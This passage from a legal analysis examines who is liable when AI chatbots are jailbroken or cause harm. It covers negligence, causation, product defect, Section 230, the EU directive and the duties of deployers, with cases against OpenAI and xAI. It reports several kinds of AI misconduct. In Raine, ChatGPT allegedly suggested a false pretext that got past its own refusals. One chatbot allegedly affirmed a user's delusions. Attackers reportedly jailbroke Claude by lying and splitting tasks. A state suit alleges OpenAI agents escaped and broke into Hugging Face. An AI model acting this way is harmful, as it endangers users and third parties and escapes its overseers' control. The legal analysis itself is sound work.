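A developer's fault often depends on what it knew about a particular jailbreak technique. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Rane discusses, a man built a haystack near the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it could catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's cottages. The court rejected his defence that he had honestly used his own best judgement.

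A developer that receives a working jailbreak and does nothing is in a similar position. The warning makes an attack more foreseeable and shows the developer where to look for a fix, so a precaution that was not worth taking before may become worth taking. The warning's specificity matters a great deal, because every developer knows that somebody will probably jailbreak its model, but knowing this does not identify a fault to repair. FAR.AI gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts of successful attacks. If somebody later used one of the same techniques to hurt people, the developer could not plausibly say that it had no warning.

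A company may also be responsible for what it should have known. Gleave notes that researchers may be afraid to report jailbreaks, because looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies and legal protections for security research may not cover it. Receiving no reports would be poor evidence that a company had been careful if it had discouraged them in this way, or if the technique had circulated publicly for months.

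After a warning, the speed of the response matters, but negligence law sets no fixed deadline. A reasonable developer would reproduce the attack, judge how dangerous it is and decide what to do while engineers work on a lasting fix. It might block more requests for a few weeks or limit the dangerous feature to verified users. Anthropic's new classifier for the Amazon technique took less than three weeks in June 2026, which suggests what a well-funded company can do under pressure. A developer could reasonably take longer over a minor jailbreak, but leaving a public jailbreak for biological weapons open for even a day might be careless. According to Gleave, developers do not guarantee that they will act on a report at all. If that is the industry's custom, a court does not have to accept it under *The T.J. Hooper*.

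A jailbreak that requires little skill is much better evidence of a breach than one that requires a lot, because it is more likely to be used and the developer could have prevented it more easily. In UK AISI's tests, one system was jailbroken with a public technique in 10 minutes, while another took specialists more than seven hours. Many more people could carry out the first attack, and the first system's developer could have found the problem by trying known jailbreaks. The second system's advantage may not last, since once a method is public, a novice may need only a few minutes to copy what took an expert seven hours to discover.

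A developer that has called an ability dangerous can hardly argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. In February 2025, according to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that point. Under the Hand test, such a statement raises the expected harm, so the developer has to justify omitting even quite expensive safeguards.

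This does not apply to everything a model refuses, since safeguards such as Fable 5's also block some harmless material as a safety margin. A court would have to look at why the developer blocked a request. It would also have to avoid giving companies a reason not to test, which would happen if an honest risk assessment counted against a company and a missing one did not. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability already has this effect. Courts can reduce this effect by also considering what a reasonable assessment would have found.

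### The malfunction doctrine

A claimant normally has to present evidence of a specific failure, such as a skipped test or an ignored report, before a jury can find a breach. This can be expensive, because most of the evidence belongs to the developer and few outsiders can interpret it. Ramakrishnan adds that independent experts may be reluctant to testify. Many people at leading testing organisations used to work for AI companies, and the organisations depend on those companies for access to models.

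He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, that alone would be enough to put the question of breach to a jury. The jury could then find for the claimant without further proof of carelessness, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Under both versions, the claimant would still have to prove the injury and its cause.

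The idea resembles an old legal rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A barrel of flour seldom falls out of a warehouse window unless somebody was careless, so a passer-by hit by one does not have to explain exactly what went wrong inside. Ramakrishnan's main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. He argues that such behaviour strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a test that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

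Even careful developers' models can be jailbroken, so a jailbreak supports an inference of negligence only if it would be much rarer with reasonable care. Suppose a jury initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have been careful or careless, then learns that specialists jailbroke the model after a day's work. If that would happen to nearly every model, the jury's estimate should barely change. Now suppose instead that a well-known prompt worked on the first attempt, and that this would happen to 80% of careless developers but only 10% of careful ones. The probability that this developer was careless then rises from 50% to about 89%. These percentages are invented, and the difference between them matters more than their exact values.

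The result also depends on how a court defines a malfunction. One of several definitions Ramakrishnan suggests is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions. Almost every jailbreak would qualify, so this definition would send even trivial or extremely difficult jailbreaks to a jury. It would also encourage developers to forbid less, because each new rule would create another way for the model to malfunction.

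Another definition covers behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers at an attacker's request would probably qualify. A chatbot that gives chemical information to someone posing as a safety inspector might not, since a person fooled by the same lie would often not have committed a crime.

A third possibility is behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. This fits jailbreaks best, because expectations can vary with the difficulty of the attack. People can reasonably expect a chatbot not to explain how to make a nerve agent just because the user says it is for a novel. They have less reason to expect it to withstand a new technique that took a team of specialists a week to develop, especially when developers openly say that no model is fully secure. Still, the doctrine works better if the claimant shows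 that comparable models resist the same attack, which is already ordinary evidence of a breach. Outsiders can often gather this evidence by testing the product, so victims of a jailbreak may need the doctrine less than people harmed by a conversation nobody can reproduce.

Ramakrishnan considers a drawback of his proposal: by making it easier to reach a jury, it gives claimants less reason to uncover a company's internal decisions than they have in ordinary negligence cases. Uncovering those decisions can warn the public and lead to regulation. He does not find the objection decisive, partly because evidence of serious wrongdoing can still increase the damages, and partly because he thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit.

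### Scholars who want a different rule

Many legal scholars think negligence is the wrong basis for AI liability. Ramakrishnan discusses Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability because courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the defendant should have taken. If current science offers no way to prevent a dangerous behaviour, Weil argues, there is no such precaution and the victim gets nothing. The argument has some force for jailbreaks, because the harder it is to secure any model, the more easily a developer can show that it did all it could, and the more often victims bear the loss.

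Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people should not play there. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer therefore cannot fully defend itself by showing that every model can be jailbroken. If a model could help a novice cause mass deaths and no available safeguard would reliably prevent this, a reasonable developer might withhold the model from the public. This argument is harder to make about an ordinary chatbot, because its benefits to millions of people may outweigh the remaining risk.

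Other scholars would keep negligence but change how courts judge care. Ramakrishnan cites Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, who suggest holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. In medical cases, courts usually give much more weight to the profession's accepted practice than Hand gave to the tug owners' custom. So a professional standard could protect a developer that followed common practice, even if the practice was poor. It would also require a profession with agreed practices, which AI safety does not yet have.

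*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's safety architecture as indirect evidence of how carefully people built it. Under this approach, the number and quality of a model's safeguards would matter more than the success of one attack. But a company can build good safeguards and still respond carelessly to a warning, so a court would still have to examine the company's conduct after release.

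### Breaking a statute

In many American states, a defendant that breaks a safety statute without a good excuse automatically breaches its duty of care. Lawyers call this negligence *per se*. This rule applies only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the claimant. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption.

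Under California's SB 53, the rule would rarely help the victim of a jailbreak. A jailbreak does not itself violate that law, so the claimant would need a separate violation, such as the developer skipping a safety test it had promised. Because the statute concerns catastrophic risks, a court might decide that it was not meant to protect victims of smaller attacks. The claimant would also have to show that the skipped test would probably have led the developer to prevent the harm. A skipped biology test, for example, would be irrelevant if the attacker used a jailbreak to carry out a cyberattack.

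The legislature's findings in SB 53 may be more useful to claimants, because they state that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This statement does not create a right to sue, but a claimant could cite it to argue that the legislature did not consider publishing a framework sufficient.

Obeying a statute does not prove reasonable care. Courts generally treat safety laws as minimum requirements, so a jury can find that a reasonable company would have done more. A developer could publish its safety framework, run every promised test and report every incident on time, and still be negligent if it didn't fix a dangerous jailbreak when it easily could have.

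## The attacker's role: causation, foreseeable misuse and product defects

A victim who proves that a developer was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. The developer can reply that a criminal chose to defeat the safeguards and then to hurt somebody. The strength of that reply depends on how foreseeable the misuse was and on whether the injured person was the user or somebody else. In most of the best-known lawsuits so far, however, the claimants say the chatbot complied with little or no resistance.

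### Factual cause

Causation has two parts, factual cause and proximate cause. To prove factual cause, the claimant usually has to show that the harm would probably not have occurred without the defendant's carelessness, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough related to the carelessness, so that a company does not pay for every remote consequence of a mistake.

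In a jailbreak case, the claimant must show that the developer's carelessness contributed to the attack, not only that the attacker used the model's answer. If a developer carelessly left out a classifier, but the specialist who jailbroke the model would have got past it anyway, the omission did not cause the attack. The claimant therefore needs evidence that the missing safeguard would have worked, such as tests in which similar classifiers blocked the same technique. Causation is easiest to show when the attacker copied a public prompt already reported to the developer, because an ordinary fix would probably have stopped it.

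The developer may also argue that the attacker could have found the same information in a library or with a search engine. If the attacker probably would have done so and caused the same harm, the model's answer was not a factual cause. But a chatbot may save an attacker weeks of work, as GAO said of its tests. If an attacker would have given up after a week of reading, the attack would not have happened without the chatbot, even if every fact in its answer was public.

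A controlled trial of the model's uplift, meaning what it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, could help here. Let p₀ be the share of similar attackers who succeed without the model and p₁ the share who succeed with it. If everyone who could succeed alone would also succeed with the model, the chance that a particular successful attacker needed it is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Civil courts generally require a probability above 50% that the attack would have failed without the model, so the model must more than double the success rate. If it raises the rate from 10% to 30%, that probability is 67%, which is enough for the claimant. If it raises the rate from 20% to 30%, the probability is only 33%, even though the number of successful attacks has risen by half. A regulator could therefore have good reason to act on an increase too small to win a victim's lawsuit. Evidence about the individual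 attacker, such as failed attempts before using the chatbot, can move the probability in either direction.

The attacker might also have switched to another company's model. If several models are equally easy to jailbreak, each developer could argue that the attacker would have used another one, and the victim might recover damages from none of them. Courts make an exception to the but-for test when two causes operate together and either would have been enough, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. The exception does not clearly apply to a second chatbot that the attacker never used. A judge might still refuse to let one careless company escape liability because another was careless too, but that decision would rest more on fairness than on the usual test.

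### The attacker as a superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. A deliberate crime is a likely example. A shop that sells a hammer is not normally liable when the buyer uses it to break into a house.

The main counterargument is that safeguards exist to prevent this very misuse. In the English case *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator was liable for the loss because keeping thieves out was the reason he had to lock the door. Under a similar rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the risk of that crime is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct careless.

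This reasoning applies well to jailbreaks. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for malware expects some people to make them, and red-teaming shows that it expects some of those people to disguise their requests and try again. The developer does not have to predict the exact prompt, just as the decorator did not have to know which thief would come in.

The argument applies only to the kind of harm that made the omission careless. If a developer neglects its safeguards against weapons instructions, and somebody uses the resulting jailbreak to write a libellous article, the libel is probably not that kind of harm. The argument also removes only one defence and does not prove carelessness. If the decorator had locked the door and a skilled burglar had picked the lock, the owner would have had no case against the decorator.

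Courts can define the foreseeable event broadly or narrowly. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that a developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make, which makes proximate cause difficult to apply. Some scholars answer that only the general type of failure needs to be foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but argues that it does not show how to divide fault between a user and a developer who both contributed to the harm.

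Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. If a court required knowledge of the particular plan, developers would rarely be liable for a user's violence. If it required only knowledge that some users are violent, almost all such violence would count as foreseeable. A more useful test would fall between these two and depend on what the gunman typed and what OpenAI's monitoring detected.

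### A defence for sophisticated attacks only

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would keep the superseding-cause defence but limit it to sophisticated jailbreaks. The developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model and possibly that the safeguards were sufficient. Krook calls it "unconscionable" for a developer to maintain weak safety standards and then rely on the defence. The paper is mainly about British criminal law, but this proposal concerns civil negligence.

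The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best evidence because it has the chat logs and knows how its safeguards work. It also prevents a developer from blaming the user for a trick that anybody could have copied from a website. But it may change little in an ordinary negligence case, because a developer whose safeguards were sufficient has probably taken reasonable care and so would win without the defence. The defence would matter more under strict liability, where a careful developer can still lose.

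The requirement to identify the user is harder to justify. The developer would lose the defence if the attacker hid behind a false account but keep it if the attacker used a real name, even though the first attacker may be more sophisticated. Requiring proof of the jailbreak itself would serve the purpose better.

Courts would also have to separate the attacker's skill from the sophistication of the jailbreak. Krook discusses a 2025 case in which Chinese hackers jailbroke Claude and used it to attack about thirty targets, succeeding against a few. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group, which suggests a sophisticated attacker. But by Anthropic's account, the hackers got past Claude's training by lying about their purpose and splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces, which are familiar methods. If the defence depends on the jailbreak, as Krook proposes, the group's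 other skills should not count in the developer's favour.

Krook also considers making it a crime to jailbreak a model, since even good safeguards can fail. But such a law could burden researchers who jailbreak models in order to report weaknesses. A law limited to people who intend to commit another crime would avoid most of this problem, but it would add little, because many of those people are already breaking the law.

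### When the user is the victim

A third party, such as someone injured by a bomb, has not accepted the chatbot's terms of use or tried to bypass its safeguards. The attacker's guilt does not count against the victim, but it can affect what the developer pays. In a California negligence case, each defendant can be liable for all of the victim's economic losses but only for its own share of the non-economic ones, such as pain and suffering. Suppose the economic losses are $2 million, the non-economic losses are $3 million, and the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer and 80% to the attacker. The developer could have to pay $2.6 million, especially if the attacker has no money.

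If the user is the victim, the developer can point to the user's own conduct. A user who deliberately defeats a warning and then follows dangerous advice bears some responsibility, and a California jury would reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that had a particular duty to prevent it.

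Blaming the user is less persuasive when the user is a child or in a mental health crisis, because such users are foreseeable and less able to protect themselves. Chat logs are important evidence in a jailbreak case because they can show whether the user worked around repeated refusals or the chatbot offered the harmful material itself. Yao proposes using chat logs as the main evidence of where an interaction departed from what the user had authorised.

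### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case of this kind concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

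OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* reports that the company relied on terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its protective measures or use it for self-harm. OpenAI also disputed causation, arguing that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

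The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in comments reported by Gizmodo that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." The dispute is partly about whether this was a jailbreak. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that Adam had got past some refusals by giving a false reason for his questions, and that ChatGPT had suggested the reason. That would count as a jailbreak in the broad sense, but a very weak one, and it is hard to call a workaround unforeseeable when the product suggests it.

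The 100 or more suggestions to seek help show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected a serious risk, which makes it harder to explain why the conversations continued. The evidence about Adam's earlier history bears on factual cause, so it could help OpenAI even if a jury rejected everything the company said about misuse.

There was no ruling on these arguments in early 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI over the Raines' opposition, and paused the cases, including any challenges to the legal basis of the claims, until a judge took over the group. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases discussed in the original request include negligence *per se*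 claims, which rest on the breach of a statute.

The group of lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible is still an open question for the families, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

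### First County Bank v. OpenAI

First County Bank's suit is in the same group but concerns harm to a third party. In August 2025, a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank, which represents her estate, sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

The bank alleges that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg when it should have challenged him or directed him to help, not that he jailbroke it. OpenAI can still argue that the killing was a superseding cause, but not that Soelberg first had to overcome a refusal. Unlike Adam Raine, Adams had no part in the conversations, so OpenAI cannot blame the victim for breaking its terms of use. The bank opposed joining the group, and the February order paused its case without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault.

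Similar claims are becoming more common. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a stalking victim's suit as one of several cases about whether ChatGPT has inflamed violence. Factual causation is often the difficult issue in these cases, because a jury has to decide whether a delusional person would have become violent anyway.

### The suits over Grok's images

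In January 2026, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York. She alleges that users used Grok to produce sexualised images of her, including one based on a photograph of her as a child, and that Grok kept producing them after she objected. The same month, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California over an image that Grok made from a photograph of her in ordinary clothes.

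Neither woman's case depends on a jailbreak. Both say that users asked for the images and Grok produced them. The users chose to ask, so xAI can still try to blame them. But a defence limited to sophisticated attacks would not help xAI, because those users had no safeguard to defeat. St. Clair's complaint to the company also matters in the same way as the neighbour's warnings in the haystack case.

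The first dispute in St. Clair's case was about where to hear it. xAI moved it to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her claims there. A ruling on location would not settle whether xAI had been careless. In the class action, a judge must also decide whether the women's claims are similar enough to try together. The civil suits over Grok were still under way in early December 2026.

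### A suit with no attacker

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, is an example of a case in which no user attacked the system. It concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

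Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while it trains and tests its models. So no user was to blame, and the models may not have had a working refusal to bypass. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If this is true, the company had specific warnings.

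Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. Under that law, OpenAI could not escape liability simply because the agents acted on their own. A company can still make ordinary arguments about causation and foreseeability, such as that nobody could have anticipated what its model did.

The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on negligence or product liability. It also relies on a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. A nuisance claim fits poorly with a single break-in at one company, which may explain why Bonta emphasises the continuing danger to everyone who relies on connected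 computers.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This argument resembles the defence of industry custom that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. Eight other state attorneys general had sued OpenAI separately in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

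### Two tests for a design defect

Claimants in many of the private suits also argue that the chatbot had a design defect, a claim about the product rather than the company's conduct. California courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

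The consumer-expectations test works best where everyday experience is a good guide. Most people would expect an ordinary chatbot not to encourage a distressed teenager to die, and they can judge this without an engineer's help. Few have any expectation about how many hours a model should resist a team of specialists trying to jailbreak it. A court would therefore probably apply the risk-utility test to a technical jailbreak.

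Under that test, the strongest evidence of a defect is a safer design that already exists. A claimant could use a comparison like FAR.AI's to show this, but would still have to address the safer models' disadvantages, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available. This difference could decide a case where neither side has a good estimate of the risk.

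The test weighs almost the same factors as the Hand test, but liability is strict, so a developer cannot escape it by proving that its staff worked carefully.

Misuse is a narrow defence. In California, a manufacturer has to show that the misuse or alteration of its product was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the only cause of the harm. Common jailbreaks would not meet that standard. Krook compares jailbreaking to a buyer substantially altering a product after the sale, but a prompt does not change the model's weights. The comparison better fits someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to stop refusing.

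### Whether a chatbot is a product, and Section 230

These tests apply only to products, and American courts disagree on whether software is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guidebook to choose wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so strict product liability did not apply to the publisher. A developer could make the same argument about instructions that a chatbot writes.

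In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. She let product-liability claims proceed over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. In October 2023, a California judge had ruled that social media platforms were not products under product-liability law, although she let the negligence claims against them continue. Neither decision binds the San Francisco court.

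The distinction between design and ideas could help the victim of a jailbreak. A complaint that a classifier failed to block a bomb recipe is about how the system works, while a complaint that the recipe was dangerous is about information. The two are hard to separate when the only harm comes from somebody reading the recipe, and developers will probably contest the point.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. OpenAI invoked it in *Raine*. However, a service loses this protection for content that it helps to create, and a chatbot composes its own answers. A developer has a better argument if the user supplies the harmful text and the model only repeats or translates it. X might claim protection for hosting a Grok image that a user posted, but xAI would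 find it harder to claim protection for generating it.

Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI, but social media litigation suggests that the statute does not block every design claim. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that the California judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 arguments in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. Those companies mostly display other people's posts, so they had a more natural claim to protection than a company whose model writes the text.

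### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union settled the first of these questions in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. A later update that substantially changes an existing model could bring that model under the new rules.

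A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, the relevant safety requirements and the needs of the people it is meant for. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. This might cover a teenager who gives a chatbot a false reason for a question, but probably not a specialist who spends a week building an attack. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival model's lower attack success rate would not be enough by itself to prove a defect.

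Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The directive's introduction gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. A developer whose defective safeguards let a criminal build a bomb could therefore owe an injured bystander full compensation, and could then try to recover some of the money from the criminal. If the injured person was at fault, however, a court can reduce or refuse compensation, which leaves room for an argument like OpenAI's in *Raine*.

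Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
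- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. For high-risk AI systems, the robustness rule in the AI Act could become one of the relevant safety requirements when it takes effect. A jailbreak would then be evidence that the system broke the rule, and the court would presume from that breach that the system was defective.

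A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence does not cover a defect that could be discovered but not repaired. Developers acknowledge that jailbreaks are possible, so they would struggle to argue that the general weakness was undiscoverable, though they might succeed with a truly new technique.

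The directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of personal data files. A company whose computers were attacked using a jailbroken model would have to rely on other laws. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive's introduction also states that information is not a product, so European developers may argue, as in the mushroom case, that a chatbot's answer is only information.

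Member states have until December 9 to write these rules into national law. A directive alone does not let one private party sue another, so victims depend on each country's legislation. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite a statute that plainly conflicts with it.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would give American victims a similar starting point. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Claims could rest on a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. To prove a design defect, a claimant would generally have to show that a reasonable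 alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test is less generous to claimants than California's, but the bill would apply in states whose courts do not treat software as a product.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so a new version would need another Democratic sponsor.

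## Liability of companies that deploy another developer's model

Most of the companies in these lawsuits built the model that allegedly caused the harm. Many more businesses pay to use a developer's model in their own products, such as a support assistant on a shop's website. If somebody jailbreaks that assistant and harm results, the victim may sue the business, the developer or both, and each has a reason to blame the other.

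### What a deployer controls

A deployer chooses the model and writes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The deployer also decides which tools and data the model can reach, who can use the product, whether to add its own filters, and how long to keep the logs. It does not control the model's training and usually cannot inspect or change the developer's classifiers.

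A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has much more control. It can retrain the model, but it has to supply any filters and monitoring itself.

A company can be a deployer without understanding how the model works. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company has "authority" over an AI system if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, even if it has no technical control over the system's operation.

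### What reasonable care could require

Negligence depends on the precautions a defendant could have taken, so a deployer's duties should depend on what it controls. A court would not expect a shop that uses another developer's model to retrain it, but it could expect the shop to test the finished product. The developer's tests cannot replace the shop's, because they did not include the shop's instructions, tools and customer records.

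A deployer's most useful precaution is often to limit what the assistant can do after a jailbreak. If the assistant looks up orders through a tool that returns only the logged-in customer's orders, ordinary software enforces that limit, and no prompt can get another customer's order out of the tool. An instruction in the system prompt never to reveal other people's orders is much weaker, because a jailbreak may make the model ignore it. The deployer can also cap refunds or have an employee approve unusual ones.

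After launch, a reasonable deployer would install the developer's updates, retest the product when the model changes, and respond to reports of jailbreaks. Even if it cannot fix the model, it can disconnect a dangerous tool within minutes. Some deployers overlook this work. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, identifies "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception about deployers' duties.

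Suppliers' rules can help a claimant show that these precautions were known and practical. In late 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* told customers to test their applications thoroughly, put strong technical limits on inputs and outputs, and set up feedback channels, as appropriate for the application. But Microsoft has an interest in giving these tasks to its customers, so a court need not treat its list as a neutral standard.

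Switching off a safeguard that the supplier provides would be hard to defend. In *USA Trends and Developments* (2026), the practising lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton imagine a trial over an AI app whose maker had disabled its filters by default because visible safeguards reduced engagement. They expect the claimants to tell the jury, "They didn't have to design it this way." Internal records of such a choice would be direct evidence that the company knew of a precaution and could have used it.

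### A retailer's assistant

Suppose a woman moves house to escape a violent former partner. A friend sends her a gift from an online retailer, so her new address enters the retailer's records. The former partner opens the support chat and uses a jailbreak to make the assistant ignore its instruction not to reveal other people's details. The assistant gives him the address, and he goes there and injures her.

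She never used the assistant or agreed to any terms. The retailer can argue that the attack was a superseding cause, but the instruction exists partly to keep addresses from dangerous people. The strength of her case depends partly on the model the retailer used. In each version below, the assistant can search every customer's orders.

The retailer chose a model that had done well in public tests and left the supplier's filters on. This is good evidence that it chose the model carefully, but it also gave a public chatbot access to everyone's address when it could have cheaply restricted the lookup tool. The claimant could win on that point without criticising the model.

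The retailer chose a cheaper model that, according to public reports, testers had repeatedly broken with known jailbreaks. The reports made an attack more foreseeable, so the retailer had more reason to restrict the tool. But the plaintiff would have to connect the reports to her injury. FAR.AI's tests, for example, concerned weapons and cyberattacks, and a model that does badly on those may be no worse than its rivals at protecting an address. A better model might also have been fooled, since support staff often have good reasons to read out a delivery address.

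If the retailer ran an open-weight model on its own computers without adding a filter, it took on work that a developer normally does for its customers and left some of it undone. It would struggle to blame the developer for failing to screen requests. If the retailer kept its logs, an expert could run the attacker's messages through filters that were available at the time. If those filters would have caught the messages, the omission probably caused the disclosure. Leaving out a filter that looked only for weapons and hate speech would have made no difference, because it would have missed a request for an address.

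Some invented numbers show why the tool matters more than the model here. Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts to get somebody else's address:

| Model | Share of attempts that succeed | Addresses revealed, open tool | Addresses revealed, restricted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| Reported weaknesses | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Open-weight, no filter | 30% | 300 | 0 |

Replacing the weakest model with the strongest prevents 290 of 300 disclosures, while restricting the tool prevents all 300 with any model. If the harm came from the model's own knowledge, as with instructions for making a weapon, the retailer would have no tool to restrict, and the choice of model and filters would matter much more.

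### Moffatt v. Air Canada

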